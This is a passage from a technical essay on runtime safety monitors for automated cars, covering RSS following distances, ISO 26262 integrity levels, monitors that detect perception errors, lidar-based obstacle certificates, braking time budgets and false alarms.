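Koopman and colleagues call a system permissive if it is free to operate without violating its safety constraints. A simple checker tends not to be permissive, because it has to assume the worst case for everything it does not measure.

They calculated RSS following distances for two cars at 25 metres per second under different braking assumptions. The distance is only 1.4 metres if the rear car can brake at more than 1 g (the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at no more than 0.3 g. It rises to 727 metres if the rear car is on ice and the front car can brake at more than 1 g. With good brakes on a good surface, it is about 40 metres. A checker that uses one fixed distance will therefore either be unsafe on ice or require more than 700 metres on dry roads.

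Nearly all of the following distance is there to allow for uncertainty. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, uses an idealised limit in which cars react instantly and brake as hard as physically possible. Under that limit, two cars with equal brakes travelling at the same speed would need no gap.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the vehicle's operating conditions into many small segments, such as flat, dry motorway or hills with patches of ice, and proving a safe distance for each. The checker switches between segments as conditions change, and can switch early, for instance before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. This makes the car more useful, but the checker can now select the wrong segment. If it selects the dry segment on an icy bridge, it enforces 40 metres where the car may need almost 700. The software that selects the segment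 is therefore part of the monitor, and both it and whatever measures temperature and grip need the same integrity level as the rest of the monitor. Manufacturers could begin with one cautious segment, for example with a top speed of 20 km/h, and add more permissive ones as they validate them.

In the experiments with *AutoAgent0*, the network without any checks had 0.445 collisions per route and a success rate of 63.4%. Adding rule-based verification cut collisions to 0.095, but the success rate fell to 60.0% because the car had only a cautious fallback when the verifier rejected the network's plans. Better information about the scene improved both figures, to 0.050 and 74.0%. Adding recovery manoeuvres, such as driving around an obstacle or reversing, selected by a large vision-language model, raised the success rate to 83.4%, the highest of any version, but nearly tripled collisions to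 0.145.

Some checks can reduce collisions with little effect on mobility. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports the effect of removing a geometric test for whether the car's outline would overlap with another object's. Without the test, collisions on 36 simulated routes rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven hardly changed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that developers should add such geometric checks first and debate the more restrictive ones afterwards.

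### Why the network must not overrule the checker

Suppose a delivery van is blocking the lane on a two-way street, and the lane check forbids crossing the centre line. The designers add an override that lets the car cross if the network reports that the oncoming lane is clear. If the network then fails to detect a motorcycle in that lane, it proposes to pull out and also reports that the lane is clear. The same error produces the dangerous proposal and triggers the override that allows it.

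In terms of coverage, let c be the share of dangerous situations that the monitor would avert on its own, and q the share of those in which the network wrongly vouches for its plan. The coverage drops to

c · (1 − q)

If the monitor alone misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the network wrongly reports that its plan is safe in only 5% of the others, a monitor that accepts those reports misses about 51 in 1,000. The network's developers would therefore have to meet the full ASIL for its report.

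Overrides are not always labelled as such. The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues counts an obstacle as a threat only if it lies within a corridor around the network's planned path. When the network plans to steer around the obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor and allows the manoeuvre. This avoids needless braking for parked cars and is reasonable in a device meant to improve an existing network. But the guard would fail Koopman's test of the malicious doer if it were the sole ASIL D safeguard, because a network could plan a path around a pedestrian and then steer differently.

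*AutoAgent0* includes another variant in its comparison with older monitors. This monitor requested braking whenever the car violated the RSS safe distance, but the braking plan replaced the network's plan only if it earned a higher overall score, which also rewarded progress. The paper reports that corrective plans could be rejected because they scored lower. With RSS, the success rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6% over 160 routes. This result is poor evidence against RSS as a safety rule, because the car could still break the rule whenever doing so scored higher.

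In the delivery van example, the designers could avoid an override by giving the checker its own sensor for the oncoming lane and a rule for how much free road the car needs to pass. Both would have to be developed to the monitor's integrity level. If the manufacturer cannot justify the expense, the car has to wait behind the van.

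## Detecting errors of perception, and monitors that are themselves learned

The motorway car's monitor cannot apply the distance rule to a lorry that its sensor has not reported. The argument for QM therefore depends on its second premise, that the monitor has trustworthy information about the car's surroundings. Many researchers have tried to ensure this by checking the perception network for signs of error. Others detect obstacles with a simple geometric method that involves no learning, and at least one operator of driverless taxis uses a second learned system as the monitor.

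### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

A monitor that watches a perception network can look for unfamiliar input, meaning images unlike the training data, or for wrong output. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that only wrong output matters for safety. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs x for which its output f(x) equals the correct answer Ω(x):

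D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set changes whenever developers retrain the network, but an input's familiarity depends only on the training data.

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can stop the car unnecessarily when the network has correctly recognised a lorry in unusual light. It can also accept an image of an ordinary lorry in ordinary daylight that the network has missed. The point at which an image becomes unfamiliar is also unclear. One image classifier in the study was right on 93.7% of normal test images, 80.4% of images at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. A monitor that rejected every image at twice the brightness would discard a correct answer about four times out of five.

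Guérin and colleagues then calculated how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would catch a network's errors. They used two networks and three collections of small images, each paired with nine sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images showed new types of object, had been blurred or brightened, or contained deliberate attacks on the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that never confused them with familiar ones. This detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios with new types of object, and it did worse with altered images and attacks.

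They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they scored detection of unfamiliar images or of wrong answers. A good published score for detecting unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that a monitor catches errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise evaluates monitors by wrong answers, and notes that the network usually gets some images wrong even in its training data. Guérin and colleagues found 127 such images among 50,000. When they fitted one type of monitor without the misclassified images, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with the same precision.

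### What each kind of monitor can catch

| What the monitor checks | Errors it can flag | Errors it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions, such as position, speed and weather | Use outside the conditions the network was designed for | Errors within those conditions |
| The input image | Errors caused by glare, fog, noise or strange scenes | Errors on images that look familiar |
| The network's confidence or uncertainty | Errors where the network's answer is a close call | Confident errors, and objects for which there is no detection at all |
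| Activations, the values computed inside the network | Errors that come with unusual internal values | Errors that come with normal internal values |
| Consistency over time | Objects that vanish, jump or change type | Objects that the network never detects |
| Agreement between sensors | Objects that one sensor misses | Objects that every sensor misses |

A confidence monitor rejects each detection whose score from the network is below a threshold. An uncertainty monitor needs more computation. It can run several networks on the same image, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measure how much the outputs differ.

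One common activation monitor stores boxes of permitted values. Developers run the training images through the network and record a set of its internal values for each correct detection. They sort these records into groups, and the smallest and largest of each internal value in a group define that group's box. On the road, the monitor flags a detection whose values lie outside every box.

Consistency checks compare a network's outputs over time. If the network detects a lorry in five successive images but not in the sixth, something is wrong. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose checking the present output, checking the recent past for oscillations, and extrapolating the current trend into the near future. They argue that in a well-designed system a single wrong output rarely causes an accident, but a persistent error can. Consistency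 checks can't detect the error if the network misses the lorry in every image, because its outputs are then consistent.

Their published results cover only checks of the current image for brightness and blur, in a system that inspects welds at a Renault plant. The checks flagged 90% to 100% of disturbed images, and between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. These figures measure how well the monitor recognises a bad image, not how many wrong verdicts on welds it would catch.

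When a camera and a lidar disagree, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. A monitor that brakes when either reports an obstacle misses fewer obstacles, but it also brakes for false detections from either sensor.

### The autoencoder in SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system. SMIRK runs in a simulator under easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

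SMIRK starts when its radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, checks whether the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder compresses the image to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size, then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained to reconstruct familiar images well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar image. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. Otherwise it applies a few plausibility rules, such as rejecting pedestrians that appear to be in mid-air, and brakes if the detection passes.

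The autoencoder keeps the car from braking for a traffic cone that the first network has mistaken for a pedestrian. It cannot catch a pedestrian that the first network misses, because it runs only after that network reports a pedestrian. Its false alarms are dangerous, since each rejects a detection of a real person.

Engineers who had not helped develop the network tested SMIRK on new images. The results below are for the 158,066 images in which the object was within 80 metres.

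| | Network alone | Network with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

All 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the only adult man in this set of images, a construction worker. The first network had missed him in only 54 images. No construction worker appeared in the training data, so the autoencoder rejected correct detections of him as unfamiliar. On the developers' own test set, which contained other figures, misses had risen only from 173 to 193.

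SMIRK still met its requirements. It had to detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and detected 94.4%. False detections were allowed in at most 0.1% of images. The network alone exceeded that limit, at 0.21%, but adding the autoencoder reduced the rate to 0.015%. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for cubes, cones or similar shapes. Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders.

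The autoencoder prevented needless braking, as its designers intended, but it would have zero coverage as a safeguard against missed pedestrians.

### Looking for missed objects

The most important error for the motorway car is a missed object ahead. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested monitors for this error, using a lidar network and recordings of real traffic. In 918 of the 6,019 moments in their test set, the network missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

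The researchers scored each monitor by the probability that it rates a random moment when the network missed an object as more suspicious than a random moment without a miss. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor based on the network's confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. The researchers think this is probably because misses happen more often in crowded scenes, where the network is highly confident about at least one of the other objects.

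Their own monitor is a small neural network that takes in statistics of the activations. It scored 0.686 using a single point in time and 0.704 using four consecutive ones, so including the recent past helped only a little. Lowering the monitor's alarm threshold lets it catch more misses, but false alarms then rise steeply.

| Share of moments with a miss that the monitor flags | Share of other moments that it flags |
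|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the last setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in about 79% of moments, so a car that braked for every alarm would hardly move. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. The test is somewhat too strict, because it counts every missed road user in the corridor, including a half-hidden car 45 metres away that endangers nobody.

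### Three monitors around a runway detector

Combining monitors helps if they catch different errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. The first uses rules to check whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, edges and disorder with the training data. The third stores boxes, or ranges of values, for the network's activations.

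They tested the combination on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not encountered in training. By a strict criterion, the network was wrong on 20.2% of them. Converted into shares of the wrong and the right results, their figures are:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Right results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
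| Activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal numbers in both columns. The first two monitors barely beat chance, and only the activation monitor clearly does. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports a similar result for driving, where two monitors built from standard classifiers did no better than a random one at preventing harm from misperceptions.

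Dario and colleagues also degraded the images with blur, fog, glare and noise. With added noise, the image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. That can be the right response when a camera is failing, and the researchers accept it because such conditions are rare. The activation monitor caught only about 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise, possibly because the noise disturbs the monitor's own input as much as the network's. They conclude that, overall, the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

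Even if the motorway car's network creates only one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours, its monitor must miss no more than one in 10,000 of these situations. The three runway monitors together miss about half of the images that their network gets wrong. Checking several images in a row may not close this gap, because a monitor that overlooks a lorry in one image will probably overlook it in the next, which looks almost the same. If the misses were independent, a monitor that misses 52% of errors in single images would miss only about one in 10,000 over 14 images, or 1.4 seconds.

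Monitors of this kind can still make a vehicle safer, for example by slowing it when the camera is dirty. But none of them performs well enough to be the ASIL D element that allows the driving network to be rated QM. The rule-based check of operating conditions is simple enough to certify, but certification would not raise its coverage above 23%.

### Detecting obstacles by geometry

Developers can give the monitor a much easier task than judging the network's perception. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect that something solid is ahead, but it doesn't have to identify it as a lorry or a hay bale. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, observe that learned detectors combine these two tasks, so a detector that has trouble identifying an object can miss it entirely. Their architecture, later called Perception Simplex, separates the tasks.

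A mission layer drives the car and can use any learned software, while a safety layer contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. The researchers' safety layer uses Depth Clustering, a conventional lidar algorithm that arranges the measured points in rows and columns, removes the ground by checking the slope between neighbouring points, and groups the remaining points into obstacles. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle that puts the car at risk, the safety layer overrides it. The safety layer also reports the error so that the mission layer can correct it and developers can use it for later training.

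*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derives the guarantee. For a given lidar, it calculates the combinations of distance and height at which the algorithm always detects an obstacle. The minimum height grows with distance because the laser beams spread out. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), which applies the method to an air taxi, gives a simplified condition: detection is certain if two consecutive lidar points come from the obstacle. If neighbouring beams are an angle ξ apart, an upright flat surface at distance D must therefore have a height of at least

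h = 2 · D · tan ξ

With beams 0.2 degrees apart, this is 57 centimetres at 81 metres, the distance the motorway car needs to stop from 30 metres per second. A broken-down lorry easily meets this condition, but a person lying on the road, perhaps 25 centimetres high, meets it only within about 36 metres. For the guarantee to cover that person, the designers must limit the car to about 70 km/h, from which it can stop in 36 metres.

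The guarantee applies only to obstacles that:

- are within the lidar's range;
- have surfaces too large to fit between the beams;
- have flat faces, as a box does;
- actually reflect the laser light back, which dense fog can prevent.

These limits exclude a thin cable across the road. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stick up, so it also excludes a hole in the road. It does not establish how a detected obstacle will move, so the monitor needs further assumptions to deal with a car approaching from the side.

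Bansal and colleagues require every algorithm in the safety layer to come with a list of its guarantees and the conditions under which they hold. The safety layer must also check these conditions while driving and react if one fails. This is demanding because it is hard to measure, for example, whether fog has made the lidar unreliable. The researchers tested the design in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They recreated the kind of missed obstacle that led to several real crashes, and the safety layer prevented collisions within the limits it had predicted.

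### The lidar certificate

Snow is a problem for such a simple detector. A monitor could ignore close reflections unless they make up, say, 10% of all lidar points, but it would then miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. If it reacted to fewer points, it would brake for snowflakes. In the certified control architecture by Jackson and colleagues, the main controller has to submit evidence for each action. The controller deals with the snow, and the monitor only checks the result.

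For the action "continue ahead", the controller removes the points that it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then makes three checks:

1. Every submitted point is at least a stopping distance away.
2. The points extend across the whole cross-section of the lane, from edge to edge and from bottom to top.
3. No gap between neighbouring points is wider or taller than a fixed limit.

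Each lidar point proves that the straight line from the sensor to that point was clear. If the points are close enough together, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be nearer than the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, it leaves too large a gap, so the third check fails and the monitor blocks the action.

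Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti and blocked it when the researchers had made the controller filter out the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller has 2,162, including the libraries it uses. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks correctly. They also used an automatic solver to confirm, for up to 100 points, that the checks rule out an obstacle of the stated size.

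The proof excludes slanted objects and tall, thin ones such as poles, because they can fit between the points. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it blocks the car for both. In very heavy snow, too few points may remain for any certificate. The certificate also assumes that the car has located its lane correctly. The researchers designed a separate certificate for this but had not yet verified it.

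Both methods make the second premise true only for collisions with solid objects above a known size, in conditions where lidar works. The monitor can guard against these collisions however poor the driving network's perception is. Neither method enables the monitor to detect that a traffic light is red or that a police officer is holding up a hand.

### Waymo's validation layer

A monitor that covers traffic lights and gestures needs perception that only learned software has achieved so far. Waymo appears to have accepted this for its driverless taxis. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes the validation layer in its cars as a "separate, AI-based safety system". The layer checks every trajectory that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. According to Waymo, it uses techniques such as reinforcement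 learning (learning by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

The description doesn't specify which part of the layer is learned. Conventional code might compare a trajectory with fixed limits while a network supplies the positions of other cars and the colour of the traffic light. Engineers could then develop the comparison to ASIL D, but its result would be only as reliable as the network's information.

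An earlier article, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), adds that the company's central foundation model produces both trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". It does not explain whether the validation layer in the car relies on these signals. If it does, an error in the shared model could affect both the proposed trajectory and the check on it.

Waymo considers the validation layer indispensable but has not published an integrity level for it or for the driving model. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said that a single end-to-end network could not meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He also said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, which is as much a reason to doubt an AI-based monitor as it is to monitor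 the driving model.

### What integrity level a learned monitor can carry

A learned monitor has the same difficulties with ISO 26262 as the network it checks, so its developers have no recognised way to reach ASIL D under the current edition. ISO/PAS 8800 and the draft revision of IEC 61508 accommodate learned components better, but developers using either must still demonstrate that their evidence is good enough.

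This undermines the argument for QM, because decomposing an ASIL D requirement leaves the driving network at QM only if the monitor achieves the full ASIL D. A manufacturer that somehow justified ASIL B for a learned monitor would also have to develop the driving network to ASIL B and show that the two are sufficiently independent. If the monitor achieves only QM, the driving network keeps the full ASIL D requirement. The manufacturer chose the monitor because the driving network could not meet an ASIL, so if the monitor is also learned, the manufacturer has the same problem with both networks.

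### Coverage against verifiability

A learned monitor can still be a good idea, because a rigorously developed monitor with narrow coverage can leave a car less safe than a more capable one that has no integrity level. Suppose the driving network creates one dangerous situation every 10,000 hours, and 60% of these situations involve solid obstacles while the rest involve things like traffic lights and gestures. A geometric monitor that averts all the obstacle cases and none of the others would leave 40% of the dangerous situations, while a learned monitor that averts 95% of both kinds would leave 5%.

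| Monitor | One dangerous situation gets through every |
|---|---|
| Geometric only | 25,000 hours |
| Learned only | 200,000 hours |
| Both | 500,000 hours |

The learned monitor alone performs eight times as well as the geometric one, but only the geometric one could reach ASIL D. All three results fall far short of the ASIL D hardware target of 100 million hours.

Some experimental evidence suggests that learned monitors will do better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision model. A learned transformation turns each set of values into a vector of 64 numbers, and the monitor rejects the image if the angle between the two vectors exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set for 5%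 false alarms, the share of people that the detector found in accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Several monitors that look for unfamiliar input reached only about 65%.

A learned monitor may also have an easier task than the network it checks, since judging a trajectory is simpler than finding a good one. It can use knowledge that nobody could write into rules. Waymo's models, for example, can recognise a burning vehicle beside a clear lane and suggest another route. (The company says that the vision-language model responsible for this is too slow for real-time control, so it could not by itself serve as an emergency monitor.)

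The main objection comes from the same experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. On familiar kinds of images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted. On six unfamiliar kinds, it found an average of only 34.2%. Most of these were cartoons, sketches and other images that a car's camera would not encounter on the road, but even in accepted images of bad weather the detector found only 71.4% of the people. A monitor whose performance drops in unusual conditions is least reliable when the driving network most needs checking, and the two may fail together if they learned from similar data.

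Developers could answer the objection by testing the monitor's coverage. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one dangerous situation in 10,000, they need to test it on about 30,000 independent dangerous situations without a miss. They cannot collect that many on the road, let alone after every retraining, but they could generate them in a simulator if the simulated situations and sensor data resemble real ones.

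Road experience is evidence about the whole vehicle but much less about the monitor. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo has passed 200 million miles, and in December 2025 it reported fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. This is strong evidence that its taxis are safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show how often the validation layer prevented a crash, and the miles were driven with many versions of the software.

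The two kinds of monitor work best together if the learned one can only add restrictions. It can make the car brake for a red light, but it cannot approve a trajectory that the geometric monitor has rejected. If the learned monitor fails, the geometric monitor still provides ASIL D protection against hitting solid obstacles, so the driving network can be rated QM for that hazard. The car has no such protection against running a red light, so the manufacturer needs evidence about the driving network as well as the learned monitor, and has to show that the two together are good enough.

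## Intervening in time: safe states and false alarms

A monitor that detects every broken-down lorry can still fail to protect the motorway car, because it may detect the lorry too late or the car may stop somewhere dangerous. The third premise of the argument for QM is that a fallback action makes the vehicle safe in the time left. Designers can gain time by letting the monitor brake on weaker evidence, but it will then brake more often when the road is clear.

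### The time budget

ISO 26262 expresses the time limit as the fault-tolerant time interval, defined as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event (*Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The system must detect the fault and reach the safe state before this interval ends (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024).

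At 30 metres per second, the motorway car needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the monitor's sensor can first detect the lorry at a distance D, the time left for everything that happens before full braking is

t = (D − v² / (2b)) / v

That gives 1.5 seconds from 100 metres, 0.7 seconds from 77 metres and nothing from 56. A monitor might use up the 0.7 seconds like this:

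| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next sensor reading | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Detect the lorry and check the network's proposal | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Confirm the alarm in three further checks | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Build up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Brake to a standstill | 3.75 s | 56 m |
| Total | 4.45 s | 77 m |

The earlier figure of 81 metres was based on gentler braking, at 6 metres per second squared, and included only the time the brakes take to respond. With the full 0.7-second delay and the same gentler braking, the car would need 96 metres to stop.

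The range sensor therefore has to detect the lorry reliably at 77 metres, plus a few metres for measurement error. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 134 metres. The monitor needs several good readings in a row at that distance, so the maximum range on a sensor's data sheet is not enough evidence.

Engineers can easily set too long a time limit. At 77 metres the car is 2.6 seconds from impact if it keeps its speed, but braking can prevent the crash only if it starts within 0.7 seconds. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* observes that the industry records precisely when a fault occurs but judges subjectively when the hazardous event begins. With a learned component, the start of the fault is unclear too. A network that never learned to recognise such a lorry has had the flaw since its release, so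 the only sensible time to start the clock is when the lorry comes into range.

Few measured times are available. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports tests of a monitor on an automated vehicle, and counts a detection as missed if it took longer than 0.5 seconds. In one experiment, the vehicle came to a stop 1.07 seconds after the monitor detected the fault. It must have been moving slowly, since a car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses less than 9 metres per second in that time. Detection took longer when a fault developed gradually into a hazard.

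The choice of computers also affects the time budget. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, a function spread over many components responds more slowly, while a central computer shortens the delays but becomes a single point of failure. Moving the monitor onto the learned component's computer to save time may therefore weaken the independence that the QM argument also needs.

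### Where a driverless car can stop

An engine controller has a simple safe state. When the E-Gas monitor cuts the engine's power, the driver can still steer and brake. But if a monitor switches off the motorway car's network, nobody is steering. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) notes that a vehicle at Level 4 or 5 must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help when a failure affects its driving.

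Stopping in the lane, the obvious candidate for a safe state, can be dangerous because other vehicles may drive into a stopped driverless car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary cars on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024. Both Fords were travelling at over 110 km/h at night with hands-free assistance switched on, and neither braked. The drivers of three stationary cars died.

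Braking in the lane is still the right response when a lorry is blocking the way, because the car would otherwise certainly crash, but it is a poor response when the network's computer has frozen on an open road. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which the vehicle must keep driving in a reduced mode from those after which it only has to reach a minimal risk condition. If the motorway car needs 15 seconds to reach the hard shoulder, some part of it must be able to sense its surroundings, plan, steer and brake for that long.

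### Adding a fallback driver

In a car with driver assistance, that part is the driver. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the reasoning behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper begins with an ordinary lane-keeping assistant. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot control a violent steering movement, so a limiter developed to ASIL D restricts the steering. The limiter needs no complex perception. The driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the function that causes it is usually rated QM. Developers can then show in road tests that it fails no more than, for example, once in 1,000 hours.

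This resembles the QM argument for a monitored network, but the limiter covers only the violent errors and leaves the rest to the driver. Werling and colleagues say that this division no longer works from Level 3 upwards, because the driver is only a limited fallback. At those levels, every component involved in detecting a dangerous situation and reacting to it has to meet high safety requirements.

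A driverless car needs an automated fallback driver as well as a network and a monitor. When the monitor rejects the network's plan, it hands control to the fallback driver, which takes the car to a safe place such as the hard shoulder. The network can stay at QM, but the fallback driver needs the integrity level of the hazards it can cause on the way, because it alone is responsible for getting the car there once the monitor has rejected the network. The switch between the network and the fallback driver stays at ASIL D, and *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) also requires it to complete every changeover within the fault-tolerant time interval.

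The fallback driver is difficult to develop to ASIL D if it needs learned perception to find a gap in the next lane. The monitor could check the fallback driver's plans as well as the network's, and brake in the lane if it rejects both. If the monitor rejects the network once in 100 hours and the fallback driver fails in one of 1,000 takeovers, the car stops in its lane once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 100. This makes the dangerous stop rare, but the design still depends on it.

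A second planner also lets the car continue its journey after the main channel proposes a dangerous path. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several architectures in simulation. Every architecture with a check detected the dangerous paths, but a car with only a basic monitor could not continue afterwards. With a monitor based on the RSS distance rules, the car failed to reach its destination in two tests with a pedestrian walking in the lane, because it had no planner that could find a way round.

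### Braking without a reason

Hard braking on an open motorway is itself a hazard. Suppose the monitor misclassifies a bridge as a lorry and brakes the car at 8 metres per second squared, while another car is following 30 metres behind at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By then the first car is 12 metres per second slower than the second, and the gap has shrunk to 21 metres. The cars collide 1.75 seconds later, with a speed difference of 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

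Engineers must rate this event separately from the collision with the lorry. Close following traffic is common (E4), and the driver behind can often but not always avoid the crash (C2). The ISO 26262 table gives ASIL B if the injuries are severe but survivable (S2) and ASIL C if they are life-threatening (S3). The requirement to avoid unnecessary hard braking applies to the monitor, since even a perfect network could not prevent the monitor from braking. The monitor must therefore brake whenever necessary, at ASIL D, and avoid braking hard without a reason, at ASIL B or C.

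The network can cause the same hazard by proposing to brake hard when the road ahead is clear, and a monitor that checks only whether the car can still stop will accept the proposal. To keep the network at QM, the designers would have to let the monitor limit such braking when its own range sensor detects nothing ahead. But if the network has correctly detected a pedestrian whom the sensor has missed, this limit weakens the braking that could save the pedestrian. Allowing moderate braking at any time reduces the conflict, because following drivers can usually cope with it.

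### How rare false alarms must be

The motorway car's monitor makes ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per check, a figure from Terrosi and co-authors, it would raise 180 false alarms an hour. For the car to brake unnecessarily only once in 1,000 hours, the rate would have to be about 3 in 100 million per check. Even once in 1,000 hours is frequent by the standards of functional safety. Schildbach gives the hardware target for ASIL B and C as one random failure in ten million hours.

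Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several in a row before the monitor brakes. If the errors in successive checks were independent, a rate of 0.005 would have these results:

| Alarms required in a row | Unnecessary braking | Extra distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 times an hour | 0 m |
| 2 | About once an hour | 3 m |
| 3 | Once in 220 hours | 6 m |
| 4 | Once in 44,000 hours | 9 m |

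Requiring four alarms in a row would meet the target if false alarms were independent, so the time budget includes three further checks. But a bridge that looks like an obstacle in one reading will probably look like one in the next. If one false alarm in 1,000 has such a cause and lasts for four checks, the car brakes unnecessarily every five or six hours.

Confirmation also delays correct alarms. If the sensor has a 95% chance of detecting a real lorry in each reading, independently of the others, it has only an 81% chance of detecting it in four successive readings. In the other cases the monitor exceeds its time budget, unless the sensor detected the lorry from further away.

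Using several sensors can shorten the wait. Werling and colleagues describe a camera, a lidar and a radar that trigger braking if at least two of them detect a pedestrian, so that one wrong sensor can neither cause nor prevent braking. In their example, the sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians. If they fail independently, the calculated probability that the vote misses a pedestrian is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the combined system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate. Voting also reduces false alarms. Three independent sensors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.005, would falsely trigger braking 2.7 times an hour by majority vote, and requiring a second check would cut this to about once in 5,000 hours.

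As the network improves, a larger share of the monitor's interventions are unnecessary. If the network creates one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours and the monitor brakes without reason once in 1,000 hours, ten out of eleven interventions are unnecessary. This gives the manufacturer a strong incentive to make the monitor less sensitive, because it is hard to make a simple monitor less intrusive in any other way.

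### The Tempe crash

Uber's self-driving division had made a choice of this kind before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car, a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator, was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed.

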